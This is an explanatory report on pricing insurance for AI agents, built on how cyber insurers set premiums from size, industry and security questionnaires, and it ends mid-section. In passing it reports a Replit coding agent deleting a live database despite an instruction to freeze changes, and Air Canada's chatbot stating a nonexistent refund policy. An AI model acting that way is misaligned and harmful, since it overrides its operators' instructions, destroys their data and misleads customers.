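# Insuring AI risk: whether AI tests and audits can set premiums as security measurements do in cyber insurance

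## What an insurer needs to know to price a risk

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause, either to the company using them or to other people. The market is young, and insurers have little record of past losses to go on. Some have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies, while others sell policies written for it. The nearest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers hacking, data theft and computer failures. Insurers have sold it for almost three decades, and they price it from a company's size, its industry and measurements of its security. Several insurers, researchers and start-ups now propose to price AI cover similarly, using model tests, audits and certificates.

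A company that sells holidays online might want insurance for a customer-service AI agent, which is software built on a large language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent explains booking conditions, changes travel dates and pays refunds of up to $500 without human approval. Insurers already seek such customers. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a policy for small and medium-sized firms. What would an insurer need to know to quote this company a price?

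An insurer first needs to know whose losses it is covering. If a company's AI agent pays refunds to customers who do not qualify, or corrupts the booking records, the company bears the cost itself, which insurers call first-party loss. Third-party loss is the company's liability when a customer or business partner suffers harm and claims compensation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after an instruction to freeze all changes. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that did not exist, and the airline had to honour it. The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI cover, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Cyber policies make the same division. *An Introduction to Cyber* (American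 Academy of Actuaries, 2023) lists business interruption and extortion among the first-party covers, and privacy liability and the cost of defending against a regulator's case among the third-party ones.

The travel company is a deployer, meaning that it uses an AI system in its own business. It probably bought the agent from an application vendor, a company that builds products on somebody else's model, as Harvey does for lawyers. A model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the general-purpose model that the vendor uses. All three may want insurance, and any of them could end up paying for a false promise to a customer. The deployer may have loaded an out-of-date refund policy, the vendor may have left out a check, or the model may have produced a false answer from correct documents. Contracts and courts determine who pays, so a liability insurer has to assess the law as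 well as the software when it sets a price.

### From claims to a premium

An insurer starts pricing a risk with the expected loss, which is how often claims occur (the frequency) multiplied by what the average claim costs (the severity). *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard textbook for actuaries, gives the example of 2 million insured units that produce 100,000 claims costing $300 million in total. The frequency is 5%, the severity is $3,000 and the expected loss is $150 per unit. Suppose, with invented figures, that the travel company's agent also has a 5% chance of causing a claim in a year, and that the average claim costs $60,000 including legal fees. The expected loss is then $3,000 a year.

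That 5% depends on the unit used to measure exposure, the amount of activity that can give rise to a claim. For home insurance, one house covered for one year is an adequate unit. For AI, Trout and colleagues consider revenue and company size crude proxies and would rather count usage, such as calls to the model. If the agent causes one claim in every 20 million conversations and holds a million conversations a year, the frequency is 5% a year. If the company sent three times as many customers to the agent halfway through the policy, claims would start arriving at three times the rate, but the company's revenue might hardly change.

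The insurer also has to pay its staff and brokers and earn a return for its owners. In the textbook's formula,

premium = (expected loss + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expenses − profit),

where the last two terms are shares of the premium. With $250 of fixed expenses, 25% for commissions and other variable costs, and 10% for profit, the travel company pays $3,250 ÷ 0.65 = $5,000. The loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, should then come out at 60%.

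Claims will rarely come to exactly 60% of premiums, for two reasons. The first is chance. An insurer with 1,000 such policies expects 50 claims a year, but the number will commonly vary by seven or so either way. Seven extra claims cost $420,000, most of the $500,000 profit it had planned. The second is that the 5% estimate may be wrong. If the true frequency is 8%, the insurer faces 80 claims in an average year and loses about $1.3 million, and selling more policies increases the loss. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988), the profit provision in a rate should include a charge for random variation, and a contingency provision should include a charge for systematic error in the estimate. An insurer that added $650 to the expected loss as a contingency would have to charge the travel company $6,000.

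For a new technology, the contingency can be the most important part of the calculation. Actuaries normally estimate frequency from past claims, and when one customer's history is too short to be reliable, the Casualty Actuarial Society allows them to use the experience of similar risks. Few insurers have a large group of similar AI agents with years of claims. The others can use outside data or rely on judgement, as Werner and Modlin say a newly founded insurer must. Severity is easier than frequency to estimate from outside data, because a data breach or a lawsuit over bad advice costs about the same whether a person or a program caused it.

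The insurer has to estimate how often losses will occur from what it can find out about the applicant. This is part of underwriting, or deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Trout and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent faces customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much a person oversees it, who in the company is responsible for its risks, and whether the company keeps logs of tests and incidents. Some of the answers may become out of date. The insurance broker Lockton has warned that autonomous transactions could call for different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). For example, having a member of staff review refunds is less reassuring if the agent pays thousands of them an hour.

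### Deductibles, limits, exclusions and reinsurance

An insurer can change the risk it takes on as well as the price it charges, for example by setting a deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays first. If the travel company pays the first $10,000 of each claim, and every claim is larger than that, the insurer's average payment falls from $60,000 to $50,000. Its expected loss falls to $2,500 and the premium to about $4,230. Cyber insurers also set deductibles in hours. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, many start paying for a business interruption only after a waiting period of 4 to 24 hours.

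A limit is the most the insurer will pay. With a limit of $1 million, the policyholder must pay $2 million of a $3 million judgment. Rare, very large claims raise the average claim considerably, so a limit can greatly reduce the insurer's expected loss. If one claim in a hundred would reach $3 million, the $1 million limit reduces the average claim by $20,000 and, at a claim frequency of 5% a year, the yearly expected loss by $1,000.

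An exclusion names a kind of loss that the insurer will not pay. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that originate in the underlying model. Three developers hold over 80% of the enterprise market for such models, so one defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. If model failures make up a fifth of the travel company's expected loss, the exclusion lowers the insurer's share from $3,000 to $2,400 and leaves $600 with the company. The exclusion will also lead to disputes over claims, because someone has to establish whether a false answer came from the model or from the vendor's configuration, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

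Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy. In a proportional contract, the reinsurer might receive 40% of the premiums and pay 40% of the claims. In an excess-of-loss contract, it pays only for large events. Werner and Modlin describe one in which the reinsurer covers half of the losses from a catastrophe between $15 million and $30 million, so it would pay $5 million if an event cost the insurer $25 million. The insurer includes the net cost of reinsurance in the premiums it charges.

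Because of these terms, insurers may pay for only part of the damage a disaster does. The NotPetya malware cost multinational companies billions of dollars in 2017, but insured losses were relatively light, according to the American Academy of Actuaries, because few companies had cover and those that did had policies with deductibles, limits and exclusions.

### Telling good applicants from bad

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest applicants to buy the most cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from others. Werner and Modlin give an example with two insurers, each covering 25,000 high-risk customers, who cost $230 a year, and 25,000 low-risk customers, who cost $130. One insurer charges everybody the average, $180. The other can tell the groups apart and charges each customer the cost for their group. Every year, one customer in ten shops around and takes the cheaper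 offer. After a year, the flat-price insurer has 27,500 high-risk customers and 22,500 low-risk ones, and its premiums fall $250,000 short of its costs. It raises the price to $185, more low-risk customers leave, and by the fifth year it is charging $197.20 and still losing money.

Trout and colleagues think AI agents are especially exposed to this. Two voice agents that give financial advice may look alike on an application form even if only one has an output filter and a person ready to take over. They also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from comparable models made by different companies. The results varied dramatically, which they attribute mostly to the developers' safeguards. An insurer that asked only about revenue and industry would miss these differences. A careful company that knows it is being overcharged can then go without cover, so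 the insurer can lose it even if no rival is better informed.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose the travel company could pay $1,000 a year for a filter that checks the agent's replies against the real refund policy, and that the filter would cut the chance of a claim from 5% to 2%. Without insurance, the filter would reduce the company's expected loss by $1,800, so the company should buy it. With full cover at a flat premium of $5,000, the company would gain nothing from the filter. With a $10,000 deductible, it would save an expected $300 (3% of $10,000), far less than the filter costs. The insurer could give the company enough reason to buy the filter by cutting the premium in line with the expected loss, which would save the company about $2,770 once the loadings shrink too, or by making cover lapse if the filter is off.

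Either remedy works only if the insurer can see the filter. To avoid adverse selection, the insurer must know how careful the applicant is when it sells the policy. To contain moral hazard, it must also know how careful the policyholder remains for the rest of the year.

### Three tasks that "pricing AI risk" runs together

An insurer prices a whole portfolio adequately when the premiums together cover all the claims and its own costs. It can do this while knowing very little about any one policyholder. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 companies with AI customer-service agents, half with a 2% chance of a claim and half with an 8% chance. If it cannot tell which is which, it can charge each company $5,000, collect $5 million, pay about $3 million in claims and make a profit. This can continue until a competitor learns to identify the safer half, or the safer half stops buying.

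Cyber insurance offers some evidence that insurers can cover their losses without pricing each company accurately. According to the American Academy of Actuaries, loss ratios on stand-alone US cyber policies stayed between 26% and 40% from 2015 to 2019, then rose to 56% in 2020 and fell to 45% in 2021. The property and casualty market as a whole ran at around 70%. The low cyber ratios show that premiums were high enough in total, but not that any particular company paid the right price. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, attributes them to insurers' use of simple proxies such as company size and economic sector, and grants that insurers had trouble pricing individual companies.

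Ranking applicants by risk is harder. The insurer has to know which companies belong to the 2% group and which to the 8% group, though it need not know why. Under the US Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, as quoted by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023), a characteristic used to classify risks should correlate with expected outcomes, but the actuary does not have to establish cause and effect. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) describes models that can consider hundreds or thousands of variables, many with little intuitive connection to the chance of a claim. Credit scores, for example, predict household insurance claims well, but customers resent their use because it is unclear how a credit score could affect damage to a house.

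To reward a safeguard by the loss it prevents, an insurer does need to know how much the safeguard itself reduces losses. Suppose that, of the 1,000 companies in the earlier example, the safer half all hold a safety certificate. The certificate itself lowers the chance of a claim by only one percentage point. The other five points of the gap exist because companies with experienced engineers are more likely to apply for certificates. The certificate is still excellent for ranking companies by risk, and an insurer could fairly charge holders about $2,230 and everyone else about $7,770. But a discount of more than $5,500 gives the riskier companies a strong reason to get certified. A company that does so lowers its chance of a claim only from 8% to 7%. Its expected loss is then $4,200, but the insurer collects only $2,230 from it. As companies get certified for the discount, the certificate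 becomes a worse predictor of losses, and if enough of them do, the insurer misprices the whole portfolio as well.

Werner and Modlin prefer to base premiums on characteristics that a customer can control and that directly affect losses, such as having a pump that keeps water out of a cellar. They warn against using characteristics that a customer can manipulate. An AI certificate could be either kind, depending on what the certifier checks.

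So a market can succeed at the first task and fail at the other two, with insurers staying solvent while their prices barely distinguish careful companies from careless ones and don't reward safety. Trout accepts that insurers give up a key tool for encouraging care if they set premiums only by size and sector. He argues that such premiums would still do some good, because a company that uses AI more would pay more and might therefore use it less. But a company would gain nothing by using the same amount of AI more safely.

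Whether AI insurance can get beyond the first task depends on the answers to three questions. How do cyber insurers set premiums, and how much do security measurements improve the risk estimates they could make from a company's size and industry alone? Can assurance metrics (test scores, audit findings and certificates offered as evidence of how risky an AI system or its operator is) help price AI risk in the same way? And do premiums and conditions of cover change what model developers, application vendors and deployers do, compared with regulation alone?

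## How cyber insurers calculate a premium

When insurers began selling cyber cover, they had few claims from which to estimate the frequency and severity of losses. AI insurers have the same problem now. Part of the cyber insurers' solution is public because of US state law, which forbids insurance rates that are "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Prices must be reasonable, must bring in enough to keep the insurer in business, and may differ between customers only as the risk differs. An insurer that sells in a state's regulated market, known as the admitted market, therefore files with the state its policy wording, its security questionnaire for applicants, and a rate schedule. The rate schedule contains the tables and formula the insurer uses to calculate each premium.

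*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) draws on 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dating from 2007 to 2017. Not every filing held every document. The sample included 34 different questionnaires, 69 different rate schedules and 67 coverage forms, 15 of which came from large insurers' websites. In 56 filings, the insurer also explained to the state how it set its prices.

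### Where the rates came from

Many insurers admitted in these explanations that they knew little. One wrote that "Limitations of available data have constrained the traditional actuarial methods used to support rates." Another set its deductibles at "what we believe to be an appropriate level" for the size of the customer. A third developed its rates by "analyzing the rates of the main competitors" and applying its own judgement. In slides for the US Federal Trade Commission, Romanosky and colleagues paraphrased these statements as "We don't know," "We're guessing" and "We're using someone else's guess."

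Other insurers borrowed from older kinds of insurance. One told the state that it could not rely on its own claims "because we have not experienced any claims over the past three years". Another estimated the trend in cyber losses from ten years of fiduciary liability claims, which are claims against people who manage money or benefits for others, because fiduciary cover had similar limits. Some started from their rates for errors and omissions insurance, which covers professionals against their own mistakes. Claims Journal (2012) also described this practice. A few used outside data, including one insurer that took its frequencies from a 2011 survey of computer crime and some of its severities from a 2003 business review.

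Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that copying a competitor's prices is common and appropriate. A competitor that has sold cyber cover for years may have based its prices on actual claims. But if the competitor also guessed, matching prices are not evidence that either insurer is right.

As a partial remedy, one regulator told an insurer to keep separate statistics on its cyber policies, review them every year and file new rates where necessary. A yearly review can correct the general level of prices fairly quickly, since the insurer soon finds out whether premiums cover claims. Correcting the discount for a particular safeguard takes much longer, because the insurer needs enough claims to compare customers with and without it.

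### One price for everybody

The simplest of the pricing methods is a flat rate, which 19 of the 69 schedules used. Fifteen charged every customer the same, and four sorted customers into broad hazard groups first. The Federal Trade Commission slides reproduce one insurer's calculation for computer attacks. The insurer assumed that 0.20% of customers would have a claim in a year, at an average cost of $49,800:

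expected loss = 0.20% × $49,800 = $99.60

premium = $99.60 ÷ (1 − 0.35) = $153

This is the premium formula from the travel company's example, with the insurer's costs and profit combined into a single 35%. Cover for network liability, which applies when a third party sues over a failure of the customer's security, cost another $227.

Insurers aimed these products at small businesses and generally sold them as endorsements (additions to another policy). A $153 premium leaves the insurer $53 for its costs and profit, and an hour of an underwriter's time would use up most of that, so it makes sense not to look closely at the customer.

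Later claims figures offer a rough check on the assumed frequency. According to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state regulators work together, endorsements made up 55% of the 4.37 million US cyber policies in force in 2024 but brought in only 4% of the premiums, or about $120 each. Insurers closed about 1,900 claims on these endorsements, 589 of them with a payment. That is fewer than one closed claim per 1,000 endorsements, whereas the filing assumed 3.7 claims per 1,000 customers for its two covers together. One insurer's filing need not match the whole market, and some claims were still open, but the figures suggest that the insurer's guess may have been too high.

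### Size, cover and industry

The other 50 schedules started from a base rate, which depends on the customer's size, and multiplied it by a series of rating factors. In the schedule on the slides, the base rate for $1 million of cover is $5,000 for a financial institution with assets of up to $100 million, $7,000 for one with $100 million to $250 million, and $11,000 for one with $500 million to $1 billion. The largest, with nearly $100 billion, starts at $45,000, so the base rate rises far more slowly than assets do.

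The customer then chooses a limit. In the same schedule, $5 million of cover costs 2.987 times as much as $1 million, and $25 million costs 8.925 times as much. The price rises more slowly than the limit because most claims don't reach the higher amounts. The insurer also makes a smaller adjustment for industry, with multipliers from 0.85 for farms, builders and accounting firms to 1.20 for hospitals, schools and companies that collect personal data.

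*Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting* (Khalili, Liu and Romanosky, 2019) works through a complete premium calculation from a filing by the insurer Chubb. The customer is a technology service provider with revenue of $6 million that wants a $2.5 million limit and will pay the first $100,000 of any claim (the deductible). The base rate is $7,500. Multiplying it by 1.2 for the industry, 0.87 for the higher deductible and 1.865 for the limit gives $14,603, and extra cover for notifying customers and managing a crisis brings the total to $15,878. No part of the calculation depends on how well the company protects its own systems.

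Insurers could disagree widely about these factors. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) reproduces part of another schedule filed in California, in which raising the limit from $1 million to $3 million adds 24.5% to the premium. The same increase adds 111% in the schedule on the slides. The two insurers may have had different customers in mind, but they also seem to have disagreed sharply about how often cyber losses reach millions of dollars.

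Woods and colleagues tried to recover those beliefs. They calculated 6,828 prices from the schedules of 26 insurers and searched for the pattern of losses that best explained each insurer's prices. The results varied widely, so the researchers combined them, on the theory that the insurers' errors would tend to cancel out. For a retailer with revenue of $50 million, the combined estimate was a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. But errors cancel out only if they are independent, and the filings show that insurers copy one another.

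### What good security is worth

Of the 50 schedules with base rates, 39 also factored in the applicant's security. The insurer asks questions and turns the answers into further multipliers. The questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues studied had a median of 26 questions, and the longest had almost 70. They covered 118 topics, including antivirus software, encryption, past incidents, contracts with suppliers and compliance with the payment card industry's security standard.

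One schedule has a multiplier for the applicant's information security policy, which sets out the company's rules for protecting its systems. The insurer asks whether the company has such a policy, and whether it reviews the policy at least once a year and keeps it up to date. The multiplier is between 0.80 and 0.90 if both answers are yes, between 0.95 and 1.05 if only one is, and between 1.10 and 1.20 if neither is. The underwriter picks the exact figure within the range.

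Suppose a company with a base rate of $7,000 wants a $5 million limit and belongs to an industry with a factor of 1.20. Before any adjustment for security, it would pay

$7,000 × 2.987 × 1.20 = $25,091.

The company pays about $21,300 if it has a security policy and keeps it current (× 0.85), and about $28,900 if it does not (× 1.15). The example is only illustrative, because it combines a base rate for financial institutions with an industry factor for everyone else, and no single applicant would face both. It still shows the proportions, and the same tables give the following comparisons.

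| Difference between two applicants | Effect on the premium |
|---|---|
| Assets of nearly $100 billion rather than under $100 million | 9 times as high |
| Limit of $25 million rather than $1 million | 8.9 times as high |
| Healthcare rather than construction | 41% higher |
| No security policy rather than a current one | 35% higher |

Security can affect the premium more than the last row suggests, because a schedule may contain several such multipliers. The formula in one Californian filing has separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and compliance, and payment card controls. If each ranged from 0.80 to 1.20, an applicant with the worst rating on all three would pay 3.4 times as much as one with the best. Few applicants are likely to be at either extreme on all three, and other schedules offered smaller adjustments. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019)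 draws on 26 Californian pricing formulas and gives a premium of $3,630 for an information company with revenue of $40 million. Discounts go up to 25%, so such a company could save at most about $900 a year.

Premium savings on this scale pay for little security work. Khalili and colleagues give the example of a firm with a base rate of $7,500 whose security improves enough to turn a 20% surcharge into a 15% discount. The firm saves $2,625, which would pay an experienced security employee for a week and a half. That saving alone gives the firm little reason to hire anyone, though it also gains from having fewer incidents because it bears the deductible and any uninsured loss.

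The questions were also fairly shallow. Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers asked whether an applicant had a password or privacy policy but seldom asked what it contained. Few asked how the applicant's computer systems were designed, and only one asked how much the applicant spent on security. A company could therefore earn the discount in the worked example by writing a document and reading it through once a year. For identical answers, one underwriter might choose a multiplier of 0.80 and another 0.90, which would make the second price 12.5% higher.

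### The ransomware repricing

Cyber insurers offered discounts for security certificates from the beginning. In 1997, American International Group underwrote a policy for internet businesses, with premiums starting at $2,500 a year. Companies with a certificate from the National Computer Security Association paid 25% less, according to getAbstract's summary of a history by the cyber insurance scholar Josephine Wolff. The policy's designer had no claims history from which to estimate how much safer the certified companies were.

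In the following years, cyber insurance came to focus mainly on stolen data. Several of the losses policies most often covered were the costs of responding to a breach, such as notifying the people affected, monitoring their credit and hiring a public relations firm. Questionnaires concentrated on the number and sensitivity of the personal records a company held. The market was small, with less than $1 billion of US premiums in 2012, and Woods and colleagues found that prices fell as more insurers entered it.

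Ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, changed what insurers were paying for. A builder holds few personal records and gets a low industry factor of 0.85, but it can lose weeks of work if it cannot open its plans and accounts. The number of records does little to predict such a loss. Coverage also varied, as almost half of the policies that Romanosky and colleagues read excluded claims for extortion or ransom, while about a third covered them.

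Ransomware losses mounted between 2019 and 2021 and pushed the US market's loss ratio above 50%, according to figures in Reinsurance News from AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. Insurers raised prices within months. The US Government Accountability Office (2021) cited a survey of insurance brokers in which more than half of clients saw prices rise by 10% to 30% in late 2020. Insurers also cut the limits they offered to some industries, such as healthcare and education. Demand for cover was also growing, and the share of one large broker's clients with cyber insurance rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020.

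NAIC's figures show how much more insurers then collected in premiums. The first column of premiums includes offshore insurers that sell to US customers, while the other two columns cover only US-based insurers.

| Year | All US premiums | Premiums of US-based insurers | Policies in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07 billion | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million |
| 2021 | $6.54 billion | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million |
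| 2022 | $9.69 billion | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million |
| 2023 | $9.84 billion | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million |
| 2024 | $9.14 billion | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million |

Between 2020 and 2022, US-based insurers' total cyber premiums grew by 164% while the number of policies fell slightly. The average premium per policy rose from about $690 to about $1,860. Part of that rise probably came from customers moving from cheap endorsements to full cyber policies, so a typical customer's price may not have risen 2.7-fold. Still, in AM Best's figures the loss ratio fell back below 50% after the surge. Insurers could respond quickly because they typically sell cyber cover for a year at a time and could raise everybody's price without knowing which customers were careless.

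### Falling prices, rising claims

Cyber insurance rates worldwide have since fallen, and by 2025 were 22% below their mid-2022 peak, according to figures from the broker Howden cited by NAIC. In the United States, prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, AM Best reported in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Total premiums worldwide still exceeded $16 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

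The rating agencies AM Best and Fitch agree that US cyber insurance prices fell, but they differ on how much the market grew and why. AM Best counted $7.5 billion of premiums in 2025, up from $7.1 billion in 2024, and attributed most of the increase to the insurer Beazley moving a block of its business from an offshore company to an American one. Fitch put the growth at nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). Beazley's transfer may also explain some of that surge, since it would add policies to the American count without adding customers.

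Claims have not fallen with prices. AM Best's loss ratio for the US market rose by 4.3 points to 53% in 2025, the first time it has passed 50% since the ransomware surge. Chubb reported that the average claim from large businesses nearly doubled, which it attributed in Insurance Journal to the higher cost of business interruptions and of lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. More claims now come from third parties. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) describes these as more complex and slower to settle, so the 53% includes estimates of the cost of lawsuits that will run for years. AM Best sees signs that the final cost will be higher than insurers have allowed for.

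In 2020, insurers raised prices as soon as losses rose. Now losses are rising while price cuts get steeper, AM Best analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News. A company that has changed nothing about its security may well have paid more in 2022 than in 2020, and less in 2026, because much of its premium depends on how many insurers want its business. A falling premium is therefore poor evidence that a company, or the market as a whole, has become safer.

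### What has changed since the 2019 study

Less of the pricing is now public because insurers sell a larger share of cyber cover through surplus lines, a market with fewer state restrictions where they need not file rate schedules for approval. The admitted market's share of the premiums collected by US-based cyber insurers fell from 73% in 2019 to 39% in 2024. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) describes a divided market, in which surplus lines insurers write policies specifically for cyber risk and admitted insurers add cyber cover to other policies as endorsements. Repeating the work of Romanosky and colleagues today would reveal a good deal about these cheap endorsements but much less about how insurers price a large company. The small discounts in the older filings may not be typical of the market now.

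Insurers also have more ways to measure exposure. The pricing-software company hyperexponential, which has an interest in selling elaborate models, describes measuring exposure to privacy claims by the number of personal records, to network security losses by the number of laptops, servers and other devices, and to business interruption by revenue. A software company with 50 employees may run thousands of devices, far more than a manufacturer with 5,000 employees. A single base rate that depends on revenue or assets cannot reflect that difference. According to AM Best, insurers are also using AI more to underwrite and to model their exposure.

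Under the old schedules, an applicant with poor security paid a surcharge. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers now often require minimum security standards before they will offer cover. This may be the largest change in how insurers use security information. Some also watch for new threats during the policy and warn customers about weaknesses. Premiums alone can understate how much security matters to an insurer, because it may turn away companies below a certain standard and charge everyone it accepts the same price.

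Pain and Romanosky conclude that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately, even though they are broadly favourable to the industry and wrote their report for the Geneva Association, an association of insurance companies. Insurers see little of what goes on inside a customer's systems, and attackers keep changing their methods.

### How far cyber pricing has come

Cyber insurers have priced their portfolios well enough to make money overall, even though they started with guesses and then faced a surge of ransomware that their rating factors did not account for. Claims and expenses together take up about 70% of premiums worldwide, according to Howden. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also infers from the industry's steady profits that insurers have priced their portfolios successfully as a whole. However, no single event has yet caused insured losses large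 enough to test the whole market, and a few more years of falling prices and rising claims could eliminate the profit margin.

Cyber insurers partly rank applicants by risk. Every schedule with a base rate separates large companies from small ones, and most separate hospitals from builders. These distinctions are easy to make and hard for an applicant to fake. The security multipliers also rank companies, but insurers mostly chose them by judgement, and the filings contain no evidence that companies with discounts went on to make fewer claims, which only claims records could show.

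The filings contain even less evidence that insurers lower premiums for a safeguard according to the loss it prevents. In *The State of Cybersecurity and Opportunities for Cyber Insurance*, Romanosky (2022) told an advisory council of the US Department of Labor that insurers do not know which security measures reduce risk the most.

A single insurer would have trouble telling from its own claims whether a safeguard works. Suppose it has 2,000 customers and 40 claims a year, and half of the customers use a safeguard that cuts the chance of a claim by a fifth. On average, it will see 18 claims from the protected companies and 22 from the others. But each number will commonly vary by four or five, and in about one year in five the protected companies will make more claims than the unprotected ones. To measure the effect with any confidence, the insurer would need either the combined records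 of many insurers or many years of its own data, and attackers would change their methods during those years. Romanosky proposed combining the answers on application forms with the claims that followed, to find which safeguards go with fewer breaches.

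## How well security measurements predict cyber losses

Romanosky's proposal is to combine companies' answers on insurance applications with their later claims. This would test a security measurement's predictive validity, which is how well it predicts future losses. An insurer records the measurement before a policy starts, counts the claims during the policy, and checks whether companies with worse results claimed more often. To be useful for pricing, the measurement must also improve on predictions based only on a company's size and industry, and it must work on companies whose claims the analysts did not use to build their model. An AI test score or certificate must meet the same standard before insurers have good reason to base premiums on it.

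Security has to be measured before the losses it is used to predict, because companies often change their security after a breach. A company that loses its files to ransomware may buy better security software within weeks. An analyst who measured its security only after that purchase would count the company as well protected, and might conclude that the software is useless.

### Questionnaires, scans and cloud data

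A questionnaire can cover the whole company, including things outsiders can't observe, such as backups and staff training. But the insurer depends on what the applicant knows and is willing to admit. A manager may believe that every account requires a second proof of identity because they have forgotten an old account that a contractor still uses. Applicants may not know even simple facts, such as how much the company spends on security, because companies often approve a single IT budget, according to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025).

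An outside scan examines the machines a company exposes to the internet, much as an attacker would, without needing the company's help. It can find open ports (the channels through which a machine accepts connections), out-of-date software and signs of malware. Bitsight and other security rating companies turn these observations into a score. A scan cannot show whether the company has working backups or whether anyone responds to its alarms. Gallagher's *Can Scanning Technologies Predict Claims?* compared five vendors' rankings of the same companies and found wide differences for some.

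*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies that link security measures to real attacks or losses, 11 from industry and seven from universities. It describes a choice between good data about part of a network and poor data about all of it. Both authors also write for the cyber insurer Coalition, which produced one of the 18 studies.

Cloud providers could give insurers data from inside a customer's systems. Google Cloud runs a programme with the insurers Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, in which customers receive up-to-date reports on the security of their cloud systems and can pass them to an insurer. Seymour and Woods argue, in a contribution to Pain and Romanosky's report, that such data could show whether a safeguard is switched on, whereas a questionnaire relies on the customer's answer. However, Google's report would not cover the customer's office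 laptops or the systems it rents from another provider, and customers whose reports show weak security may decide not to share them. Almost all the evidence on claims comes from questionnaires and scans. The reviewed studies that used technology companies' internal data counted infected devices and hijacked accounts, which may not lead to an insured loss.

### Matching questionnaires to claims

The best-known questionnaire study is Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Marsh McLennan owns one of the largest insurance brokers, so it holds both its clients' answers to a long security questionnaire and records of their claims. It started from 12 safeguards, or controls, that insurers commonly require:

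- multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
- endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that looks for attacks on laptops and other devices
- privileged access management, which restricts administrator rights
- hardening, which replaces weak default settings with secure ones
- patching, or installing security updates
- email filtering
- logging and monitoring
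- staff training
- replacing or protecting obsolete systems
- backups
- planning for incidents
- managing suppliers' risks

The analysts left out the last three because they wanted controls that mainly affect how often attacks succeed, and not how much damage they do. They turned the answers about the other nine into yes or no and matched them to incidents between November 2020 and November 2021. An incident could be a paid claim or a "notice of circumstances", a warning to the insurer that did not lead to an insured loss. For each question, they calculated

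signal strength = share of "no" companies with an incident ÷ share of "yes" companies with an incident.

A signal strength of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. The highest was 5.58, for software that automatically enforces secure settings across a company's systems. Companies with such hardening were "nearly six times less likely" to have an incident, according to Marsh McLennan's (2023) press release. The analysts called the result an eye-opener because insurers had mostly been asking about endpoint detection and response, multifactor authentication and privileged access.

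During the year, 9.6% of all the companies had an incident. The last two columns of this table combine that rate with the share of companies that had each control to show roughly what each ratio means for an insurer.

| Control | Companies that have it | Signal strength | Incident rate with it | Incident rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 8% | 45% |
| Managed administrator rights on computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4% | 12% |
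| Advanced endpoint security | 82% | 2.23 | 8% | 18% |
| High-severity flaws patched within 7 days | 24% | 2.19 | 5% | 11% |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 89% | 1.76 | 9% | 16% |
| Critical flaws patched within 7 days | 53% | 1.57 | 8% | 12% |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but it would do little to help an insurer price most of its customers, because only one company in 25 lacks it. For the other 24, a "yes" lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 9.6% to about 8%. Asking about administrator rights is more useful, because the answer separates the third of companies with about a 4% chance of an incident from the rest, which have about a 12% chance. The hardening ratio is also likely to be the least certain. Marsh McLennan published neither the number of companies nor a margin of error, but in a sample of 1,000 the ratio would depend on about 40 companies that answered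 "no".

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) performed surprisingly badly. Requiring it for remote logins had a signal strength of 1.25, but requiring it for administrators scored 0.85 and for the most sensitive data 0.84, meaning that companies with either of those two requirements had slightly more incidents than companies without it. Only companies that said they required MFA in all three cases did clearly better, with a combined signal strength of 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents.

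The study also doesn't properly test prediction. The analysts matched the answers to a year of past claims and did not say that every company had answered before the year began. If some companies bought MFA after an attack and then filled in the form, MFA would look less effective than it is.

### Why the 2025 effects are smaller

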